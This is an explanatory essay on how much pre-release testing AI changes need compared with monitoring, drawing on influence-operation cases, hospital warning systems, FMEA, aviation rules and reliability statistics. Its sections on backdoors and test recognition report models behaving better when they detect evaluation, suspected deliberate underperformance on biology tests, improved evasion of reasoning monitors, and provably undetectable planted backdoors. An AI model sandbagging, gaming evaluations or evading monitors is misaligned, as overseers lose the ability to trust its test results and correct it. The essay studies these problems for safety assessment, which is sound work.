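The Russian operators gave themselves away through the reports they wrote for their superiors. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write these reports and less to make fake material. The reports mentioned the Social Research Center, a sham research organisation in Latin America. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), its local staff did not know that Russians ran it, and they seem to have produced most of its original content.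 Their interviews with local experts would have left no trace in the operators' ChatGPT accounts if the operators had not described the project to their superiors.

The effects occurred even further from the platform, and investigators had to connect press reports of them with what they had found in ChatGPT. The operators said in their reports that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

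Some of what OpenAI could see was also untrue. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the company could not corroborate all of the operators' claims, and that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Internal reports used misleading calculations to exaggerate the campaigns' effects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. In these cases, a developer that judged the harm only from its own logs would have overestimated it.

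The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to polish articles and draft emails offering them to editors. They published under the names of seven invented journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published over about 15 months from July 2025 to October 2026. Other companies held some of the clues. Instagram's information about one supposed American writer placed the account in Iran, and X showed that the same persona had connected through an app for West Asia. Banning the ChatGPT accounts did not remove any of the published articles.

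A test before release would probably have done little to prevent either campaign. Testers can check whether a model refuses to forge a document, but almost anyone else could legitimately ask for a progress report or a tidier article about foreign policy. The deception lay in who was asking and what they did with the text. This fits OpenAI's general view that monitoring is the better way to deal with manipulation, although here the monitoring depended on the operators' carelessness and on evidence from outside the company.

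### Warnings that change the outcome

Some hospitals use software that warns doctors when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If a warning leads to successful treatment, the patient stays well, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Statisticians call a prediction performative when people's response to it changes the predicted outcome.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 400 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The software flags 1,000 patients, including 300 of those 400. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent two thirds of the deteriorations in that group. Later, an update makes the software worse, so its 1,000 warnings include only 200 of the 400. Around the same time, the doctors tire of false alarms and stop acting on the warnings.

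| Situation | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | Warnings that seem correct | Deteriorating patients whom the software flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good version, nobody acts on it | 300 | 100 | 30% | 75% |
| Good version, doctors treat flagged patients | 100 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| Faulty version, nobody acts on it | 200 | 200 | 20% | 50% |

The number of patients who deteriorate doubles from 200 to 400 between the second row and the third. Yet the share of warnings that seem correct also doubles, and the software still flags 50% of the patients who deteriorate. A developer that monitored only these two percentages would conclude that the update had helped.

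Retraining on such records can turn the distortion into a real fault. In the second row, treatment kept the share of flagged patients who deteriorated to 10%. A new version trained on those results may learn that similar patients are at low risk and stop warning doctors about them. Those patients would then miss the treatment that had kept the earlier ones well.

One proposed way to monitor these systems is to count only patients who received no extra treatment, so that treatment cannot affect the result. But doctors tend to leave the least ill patients untreated, which makes the warnings look less accurate than they are. Comparing patients with similar test results and medical histories reduces this bias if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors, but a doctor may have acted on something nobody wrote down, such as how pale the patient looked.

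Withholding some warnings at random gives a cleaner comparison but harms patients. If the hospital withheld 5% of the good version's warnings, or 50, about 15 of those patients would deteriorate instead of five. Most hospitals would not accept ten avoidable deteriorations to measure a system they already believe in. Counting all patients who deteriorate is safer and would have revealed the doubling in the example, but smaller changes in the total can also come from the season or a different mix of patients.

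A silent trial before release avoids much of this difficulty. The hospital runs the software on current patients but hides its warnings from doctors, so the warnings cannot affect treatment. In the example, such a trial would correctly find that the good version flags 75% of the patients who deteriorate. The result is reliable only if doctors on the same wards are not already using an earlier version. A silent trial also does not test whether doctors will act on the warnings.

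Transferring a chatbot's difficult conversations to another model can also hide the first model's weaknesses. Since 2025, OpenAI has transferred sensitive conversations from some of its models to safer ones. A model whose hardest conversations go elsewhere will have a better record in live use, but that record is weak evidence of how it would behave if the transfer stopped working. Staff can find that out before release by giving the model such conversations directly.

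### Planted backdoors

Someone who trains a model for others can hide a backdoor in it, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company can tell a paying customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the application.

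The researchers proved that a dishonest trainer can do this to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) without a tester being able to detect it. Even a tester who could run inputs through both the original and the altered version could not, in any realistic amount of time, find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which much of computer security also relies on.

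For two simple kinds of model, they proved that even full access to the weights and training data would not help the bank tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one. The proof assumes, as researchers believe, that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems.

Neither more testing nor longer monitoring can overcome this result, because ordinary applications produce ordinary decisions. The bank might eventually notice that some borrowers do not repay, but it would have little reason to suspect the model. The proofs concern classifiers, the stronger one covers only two training methods, and both assume a skilled and dishonest trainer, so they do not show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable. They do rule out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted source as free of backdoors.

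Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss protections that do not require finding the backdoor. The trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. Such proofs take much more computing than the training, and they are better suited to a company that only rents out machines than to one that also contributes its expertise. The bank could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive that. It could also add random noise to each application before the model reads it, but this helps only if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. So for a developer that builds on someone else's model, the choice of supplier and control over the training may matter more than any test of the finished product.

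An audit can miss hidden behaviour even when it is less well protected than in these proofs, as Kempf and colleagues found with the model trained to assume that its user was female.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can arise without anyone planting it. The 2025 article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the model showed such awareness about 13% of the time in Anthropic's tests, much more often than earlier models. After recognising a test, it generally behaved unusually well.

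To examine the effect, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity that were associated with suspicious or artificial content and had grown stronger during training. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a harmless cause, that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent, but it could not rule out that awareness had lowered the rates of deception it measured.

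The effect has grown since then. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model before release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

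OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted in Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour for the new model because it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

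The biology results show how hard such scores have become to interpret. On some of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Zvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Evaluators also use different questions and give models different tools, which could also explain the results. We can't distinguish these explanations from the results alone.

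Running more tests does not correct the error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it judges to be real and 0.1% of those it judges to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate in real use. If the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 0.11%. The new version appears 43% safer, and running ten times as many tests would only measure this false improvement more precisely.

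More realistic tests address the cause. GPT-5.2 hardly distinguished OpenAI's replayed conversations from real traffic, so it probably behaved in them much as it does in use, though later models may be better at telling the difference. Experiments like Anthropic's can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. Monitoring after release can also show whether a model misbehaves more often in live traffic than in tests, but this check is weaker if the model recognises monitoring too, as Transformer reports GPT-6 Astra does.

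The table compares the failures by the evidence they leave and by what a test before release can add.

| Failure | Trace | Who could see it | How soon | Would a test before release do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, severe answer | A few harmful answers among millions | The developer, if monitoring covers and flags them | After the first harm, or never | Yes, with hard cases and forecasts |
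| Loss of skill | Worse work when the tool is absent | Hospitals or employers that pool their records | Months to years | Only a long trial |
| Emotional dependence | Changes spread over many conversations | The user, relatives and partly the developer | Weeks to months | Partly; tests judge answers, not their lasting effect |
| Weapons misuse | Questions that may look innocent, then an attack | The developer sees the questions, the authorities the attack | Possibly only after the attack | Yes, by measuring what the model can teach |
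| Influence campaign | Drafts and reports, then published articles | The developer, other platforms and journalists | Possibly more than a year | Rarely, because most requests look legitimate |
| Outcome changed by the warning | Misleading success rates | A hospital that also records treatments | Months | Yes, in a silent trial without an older version in use |
| Planted backdoor | None in ordinary use | Whoever holds the key | Possibly never | No; safety depends on control over training |
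| Recognition of tests | Better behaviour in tests than in use | The developer, by comparing the two | After release, if monitoring catches the difference | Only if the model takes the test for real use |

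## Choosing the amount and kind of testing

Before a release, a developer has to weigh how severe a failure could be, how likely it is, how soon staff would notice it, and how much of the harm they could undo. The expected-loss formula combines these factors if the developer has a reasonable estimate of each. Often the developer has only rough scores, and the way it combines them can determine which failures staff test for at all.

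### The trouble with multiplying scores

Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) have traditionally multiplied its scores for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A high detection score means existing checks will probably miss the problem. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that an analysis can have hundreds of entries, so teams use the product of the scores to decide what to work on first.

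Suppose an update to a hospital's chatbot could cause two failures. A wrong dose that might kill a patient scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, for a product of 60. Muddled appointment letters score 4, 5 and 4, for a product of 80. A team that starts with the highest product will work on the letters first and may run out of time before it gets to the dosing error.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* objects, among other things, that multiplying ranks is not meaningful. If each extra point stands for a doubling of the harm, the frequency or the chance of missing the problem, then multiplying the real quantities corresponds to adding the scores. The dose totals 15 and the letters 13, so the dose would be four times as serious. Real scales rarely have such even steps, so adding the scores is not reliable either.

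Some companies multiply only severity and occurrence. In the example this produces a tie at 20, and it ignores detectability altogether.

### Priority tables

In 2019 the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with tables. Engineers look up the scores in the tables to find a priority for action. If the priority is High, the team must reduce the risk or write down a strong reason for leaving it alone. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, the team need not act. Severity has the most influence on the priority and detection the least.

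These are the priorities for failures with a severity of 9 or 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The tables give both the wrong dose and the appointment letters a Low priority, so the two are tied and the letters no longer rank higher. But if the detection score for the dose rose from 3 to 7, its priority would go from Low to High. Detectability has its largest effect on failures like this one, which are severe but fairly rare.

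The tables do separate more extreme cases. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure that scores 10, 8 and 3 with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, although the first failure could kill a customer and the second would cause minor annoyance. The tables rate the first High and the second Medium. Barsalou also tried both methods on 10,000 random combinations of scores. The tables gave High priority to 3,199 of them, including 249 whose product was below 100, the study's threshold for action. Real scores are not random, so the share in practice could be quite different.

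In these tables the detection score still describes checks before delivery, but the handbook has a supplement for products that monitor themselves. Quality Training Portal, a training website, explains that the supplement replaces the occurrence and detection scores with ratings for frequency and monitoring, and takes into account whether the system can respond to a failure to reduce the harm. An automatic rollback would count as such a response. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for FMEA, includes the same supplement. But there is no separate score for recovery time or the harm that remains afterwards, so the developer has to assess reversibility separately.

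### Hidden faults in aircraft

Aviation has a special rule for latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until something else fails. For example, if an aircraft's backup pump breaks while the main pump is working, the fault has no effect and nobody notices it until the main pump fails too.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the US rules for large aircraft, particularly section 25.1309, to limit this danger. Manufacturers must eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a serious accident or, if that is impractical, shorten the time these failures can stay hidden. Manufacturers are exempt if the system would still meet the limits for serious accidents with the latent failure already present.

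A stricter test applies when two failures together could cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. It must also show that, with one failure already present, the chance of the catastrophe is "remote", meaning unlikely to happen to any one aircraft in its lifetime, though it may happen several times across many aircraft. The combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

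Suppose the main pump fails once in ten million hours, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is already broken. The chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this as the figure most often quoted for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. The design still breaks the new rule, because 1% is ten times the limit for hidden failures. A warning light or regular inspections would solve the problem. If the backup breaks on average once in 100,000 hours, inspecting it every 100 hours keeps the chance of a hidden failure below about 1 in 1,000. Any inspections the design needs to meet the limits become mandatory maintenance.

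The filters around an AI model can fail in the same way. If an update disables a filter that blocks dangerous answers, users notice nothing as long as the model itself refuses. A later update that weakens the refusals then does far more damage than anyone expected. Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2025, when removing a workaround exposed an older fault in its token-selection software. Testing the model and filter together can give a good result even when one of them has stopped working, so a developer can apply the aviation rule by testing the model with the filter switched off and testing the filter separately with planted cases.

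### Three changes, graded

The table gives illustrative grades for three imaginary changes, based on the worst failure that seems plausible for each. The detection scores use the scale of expected waits from the discussion of monitoring, so combining them with the car industry's tables gives only a rough comparison.

| | One line in a hosted system prompt | New weights served through several clouds | Open-weight release |
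|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible failure | A coding tool writes poorer code | Wrong medical advice in customers' products | Attackers use a modified copy |
| Severity | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Product | 192 | 224 | 200 |
| Priority in the tables | Medium | High | High |
| Recovery time | Less than an hour | About two weeks | No recall possible |
| Remaining harm | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 4 |
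| Tests to add | Broader evaluations, removal tests, a soak period | A longer trial, tests on every platform, expert red-teaming | Adversarial fine-tuning, expert red-teaming, independent review |

The products are almost the same, and the open weights rank below hosted weights that staff could still withdraw. The priority tables rate the prompt line differently from the two sets of weights, but rate both sets the same. The tables are also very sensitive to optimistic scoring. If the team lowered the occurrence score for the open weights from 2 to 1, the priority would fall from High to Low. A developer should therefore look at recovery time and remaining harm separately, and should use a low occurrence score to justify an irreversible release only if it has strong evidence for that score.

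After changing a line in a prompt, staff can restore the old version within minutes, but they may need weeks to notice that the model's code has become slightly worse. The extra tests should therefore look for small losses of quality, using broader evaluations and tests that remove parts of the prompt, like those that exposed the problem with the word limit in Claude Code.

Removal tests, which measure the effect of deleting one line at a time, are useful because instructions interact. According to Anthropic, the word limit caused the loss in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line in an otherwise empty prompt might have missed it. The loss appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but another instruction might help one model and harm the next. Anthropic now evaluates each prompt change separately for each model, and has told its staff to apply model-specific instructions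 only to the model they were written for.

Removal tests can require many answers. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 answers per version, so testing a 40-line prompt, which requires 41 versions, takes about 73,000. At 5% significance, about two lines with no effect would appear to matter by chance. Deleting one line at a time can also miss an effect that either of two lines can produce alone, because the remaining line still produces it. Testing all 780 pairs would be excessive, but engineers can delete whole groups of related lines and examine a group more closely only if deleting it makes a difference.

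Red-teaming would add little when testing a one-line change about the length of answers. A one-line change that lets the tool delete files without asking should get expert red-teaming in addition to other tests, because its worst failure is much more severe.

Recovery from a fault in the new weights is slow mainly because other companies control part of it. Suppose staff discover a fault ten days after release, then need up to a day to restore the old weights on their own service and 14 days to restore them on every cloud. If all platforms receive the new weights at once, some cloud customers have the fault for 24 days. If the developer releases them only on its own service for the first two weeks, its own users have the fault for up to 11 days and cloud customers never receive it. A longer trial on the developer's own service is therefore the most valuable addition, provided that its users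 make requests similar to those of cloud customers.

Such a trial cannot reveal faults in a cloud company's hardware or software, so staff should also run the same questions on every platform before it goes live and compare the answers. Expert red-teaming is also worthwhile because new weights can change a model's behaviour on any subject, and bad medical advice can do permanent harm. Doctors and other specialists have limited time, so the developer can have them start with the subjects where an automated comparison finds the largest differences between the old and new versions.

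For the open-weight release, a trial helps only while the developer still hosts the model, so the main evidence has to come from a worst-case test such as the adversarial fine-tuning that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Independent review is also easier to justify than for the other changes, because a mistaken release can't be undone and the people deciding may be eager to publish. The reviewers need the full results, including tests that the developer considers failures, and enough time to request more tests before the publication date.

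A release doesn't need every available test just because it is irreversible. For example, the worst failure of a small open model that transcribes speech might have a severity of 4. Trying to turn the model into a biology expert as a test would waste money, but a long test of its accuracy with many languages and accents would still make sense because nobody can recall the model.

### What a clean result can prove

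A low occurrence score is a claim about how rarely something fails, and tests can support such a claim only up to a point. If a failure occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule:

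After n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule means that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. A developer therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that failures occur in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 474,000 trials in total to show the same bound. A service with a million conversations a day could meet this bound and still produce almost ten failures a day.

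Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. For an observer with no other information, a program that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. In general, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count conversations instead of hours, a model that has passed 300,000 trials has about a 23% chance of getting through its next million conversations without a failure.

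These calculations depend on assumptions that AI tests often violate. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* names two: whoever judges the results never makes a mistake, and each case is as likely to appear in the test as in real use. If an automated grader recognises only half of the failures, the developer needs 600,000 trials instead of 300,000. Experts work too slowly to grade that many answers.

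The trials must also be independent. Running 1,000 scenarios 300 times each produces 300,000 results, but for a fault that depends on the scenario, this is little better than running 1,000 trials, which can only support a bound of 0.3%. The bound does not cover attackers, who choose their requests to cause a failure, and it is too low if the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

In aviation, the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing in practice. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, likewise consider it impractical to prove that self-driving vehicles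 have few enough fatal accidents simply by driving them. Testing is more practical for chatbot developers because they can run many conversations at once. OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million when it tried its forecasting method. Developers can therefore test for failure rates of one in 100,000, but not one in a billion, when a machine can recognise the failures.

Longer testing also brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose engineers repaired each fault as they found it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. After a while, a different kind of test is likely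 to be more useful than a longer run of the same one.

### Evidence from the previous version

A developer that updates its model every month cannot test each version from scratch. If the old version worked well for a billion conversations, that should count in the new version's favor, but strictly speaking it is evidence about a different system.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much of the old record an assessor may use. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires assessors to state only beliefs that they can defend. It then finds the most pessimistic conclusion that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old version's failure rate, pA, and has confidence c that the new version is no worse:

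Highest expected failure rate of the new version = 1 − (1 − pA) × c

If the old version failed once in 100,000 cases and c is 99%, the result is about 1%, a thousand times the old rate. The result is this high because the method allows for the new version failing every time if it is worse.

Even a modest test rules that out. If the new version passes 10,000 trials, the same worst-case reasoning gives an expected failure rate of about 1.04 in 100,000, nearly as low as before the change. The 10,000 trials alone would support a bound of only 3 in 10,000. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the 99%, which the developer has to justify.

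Past updates provide some evidence about whether the next one will be harmless. For an observer with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. Twenty harmless updates therefore support about 95% confidence in the next one, and 98 support 99%. This assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, so a record of small prompt edits is weak evidence about a new model. Many small repairs also do not necessarily make a system reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large programs eventually reach a stage at which the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

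The old version's record can even mislead. Littlewood and colleagues found that using it as the starting estimate for the new version gives results that are too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be better. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which confidence in a new vehicle rose as its predecessor completed more trips without failure, but began to fall after about 500 million trips. The assessor believed that the new vehicle was probably no worse than the old one, but not that this would be true however good the old one was. Under the most pessimistic reading of that belief, overwhelming evidence for the old vehicle suggests that it was exceptionally safe and that the new one is worse.

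The effect disappears if the new version is probably no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so that the new system can fail only where the old one already did. By this reasoning, a developer that adds a filter to an unchanged model can carry over much of the model's safety record, as long as the filter does no harm of its own. Retraining is different, because new weights may fail on requests that the old ones handled well. Until staff test the new version, the guaranteed confidence in it can only approach the confidence that it is no worse than the old one, for example 99%, however long the old version has run without failure.

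### When tests and monitoring miss the same faults

The strongest argument against extra testing is that it may fail in the cases where the developer needs it, because a fault too subtle for monitoring to catch may also be too subtle for tests.

Research on redundant software supports this worry. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. In experiments, this improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

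Suppose tests and monitoring each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, only 1% of faults would escape both. But suppose 90% of faults are easy and each method misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each method misses 82%. Each method still misses 10% overall, but 6.8% of faults escape both, even if misses are independent within each group. Tests and monitoring probably miss more of the same faults when the developer uses the same language model to grade tests and to monitor live traffic, because any mistake in that model's judgment affects both.

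The size of the overlap depends on why monitoring misses the fault, and in several situations a test has information that monitoring lacks:

- Test designers can know the right answer. A pharmacist, for example, can write 1,000 questions with verified doses.
- Testers can plant difficult cases, so a request that appears once in a million conversations can make up the whole of a test.
- Staff can give both versions identical questions, which removes much of the variation that hides a small decline in live traffic.
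- Researchers with access to a model's internals can alter its activity or retrain it and see what it then does. Nobody could safely try this on customers.

Tests help little or not at all against well-made backdoors, models that recognise tests, or harms that depend on months of use, who is asking, or what people later do with an answer. A developer can double its testing budget for these and learn almost nothing more, so it should spend the money elsewhere.

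### Alternatives to more testing

A developer that cannot test how an agent will behave in every inbox can instead build in reversibility, for example by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it so that the user or a monitor can stop it.

Better monitoring helps when the evidence exists but nobody collects it, such as evidence of how well doctors perform unaided. The developer should set up the monitoring before release, because otherwise it will have no earlier figures to compare against.

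A developer can also reduce the harm that an undetected fault could do. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Suppose an AI developer's tests support a rate of one dangerous action in 10,000, but only one in a million is acceptable. An independent safeguard that stops 99% of those actions would reduce the rate to the acceptable level, though it would stop fewer if it tended to fail on the same cases as the model. Removing the tool that makes the action possible would be more reliable.

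If none of these measures is enough, the developer can limit access. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

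More testing could hardly have shown whether a general release was safe. Tests can measure how well a model exploits software flaws, but they can't identify which of millions of users would use it to attack somebody, and a security professional's requests look much like an attacker's. Restricting access reduces this problem because the developer chooses the users. The developer can also withdraw the model more easily from a few organisations than from the public, and defenders get time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool.

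The restriction had drawbacks. Organisations outside the programme could not use the model to find their own flaws, and Anthropic decided who could join. Anthropic could also learn little from a few expert users about how the public would behave. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. It could learn how those safeguards worked with ordinary users only after that release.

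Refusing to release a model at all makes sense if its worst failure would be permanent, tests cannot rule that failure out, and no restriction would contain it. But one company's restraint may protect the public only for a while. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which in Z.ai's own tests rivalled Claude Fable 5 at finding security flaws.

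## How regulators and AI developers apply the two grounds

Several laws and company policies already require more testing for some changes than for others, usually because the change adds something, such as a dangerous capability or a new purpose. Many of these rules mention reversibility, but mostly to single out whole types of risk, and seldom to decide how much testing a particular release needs. Fewer mention detectability, and one of OpenAI's criteria can exclude harms because they are hard to see.

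### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers risks of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that staff could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

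OpenAI tracks a capability closely, and measures it for each release the framework covers, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale described above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
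- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five in 2025.

The last criterion comes close to the idea of remaining harm, because a rollback comes too late if people feel the harm at once and doesn't help if nobody can remedy it. But the criterion classifies types of risk rather than individual changes, so biological weapons are on the list whether the developer is about to publish a model's weights or edit one line of its prompt.

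OpenAI assesses whether an individual change has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The assessment covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, as well as any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. It covers an incremental update only if the update makes the model unexpectedly and significantly more capable.

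Releasing weights can trigger a new assessment because the earlier one relied on the model being hosted. OpenAI may argue that a hosted model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests, monitoring stops malicious users before they do too much harm, or only trusted people have access, but none of these arguments holds once the weights are public. OpenAI also adapts its tests to the form of release. If it intends to publish a model's weights, it fine-tunes the model to test it, as it did with gpt-oss. Reversibility therefore affects the testing even though it is not named in the trigger.

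The argument from monitoring depends on how quickly the developer detects misuse. Suppose an attacker would need a model's help for three weeks. Monitoring that closes the account after two days could support the argument, but monitoring that takes 40 days could not, and the developer would then need stronger evidence that the model refuses. OpenAI refers only to "an acceptable time frame", without giving a figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, considers the new version clearly better than the old one. It objects, however, that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, so that OpenAI has not committed itself to much.

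OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on every covered model. Its Safety Advisory Group can then request "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, if it needs more evidence to make a recommendation. The group could reasonably want more evidence for a release that nobody can undo, but it decides whether to ask for it.

### Harms that are hard to measure

The "measurable" criterion concerns testing for a capability before release, not detecting harm afterwards. Weapons misuse is hard to see in live traffic, but experts can test what a model can teach, so weapons misuse meets the criterion. A harm that is hard to see in traffic and that nobody knows how to test for fails it, even though developers know least about this kind of harm.

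OpenAI has a practical reason for the restriction, since staff cannot use a threshold to decide when to act if nobody can measure it. The company also keeps a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, and it promises to develop threat models and evaluations for them. Nuclear and radiological threats are on this list, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI continues to study the risks on the second list, but it does not guarantee a test for them before each major release.

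Another research category is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real conditions. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Both practices require more caution when the evidence is poor. A developer could not apply them to every conceivable harm and still release anything.

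Slow harms may also fall outside OpenAI's criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. In the earlier worked example, a leak of confidential documents did 10,000 units of harm at once. A fault that does 100 units a day and goes unnoticed for 400 days does 40,000 units, but not instantaneously. This harm may not be irremediable either, since the developer could have stopped it at any time had anyone known. OpenAI could close this gap by also counting harms that are likely to go unnoticed for a long time.

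### Whether to test for manipulation

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion has provoked the clearest dispute over whether monitoring can replace testing. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a separate risk. A model would have reached the highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

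A year later, OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject of "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework, published on May 28, explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, but the newer document also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

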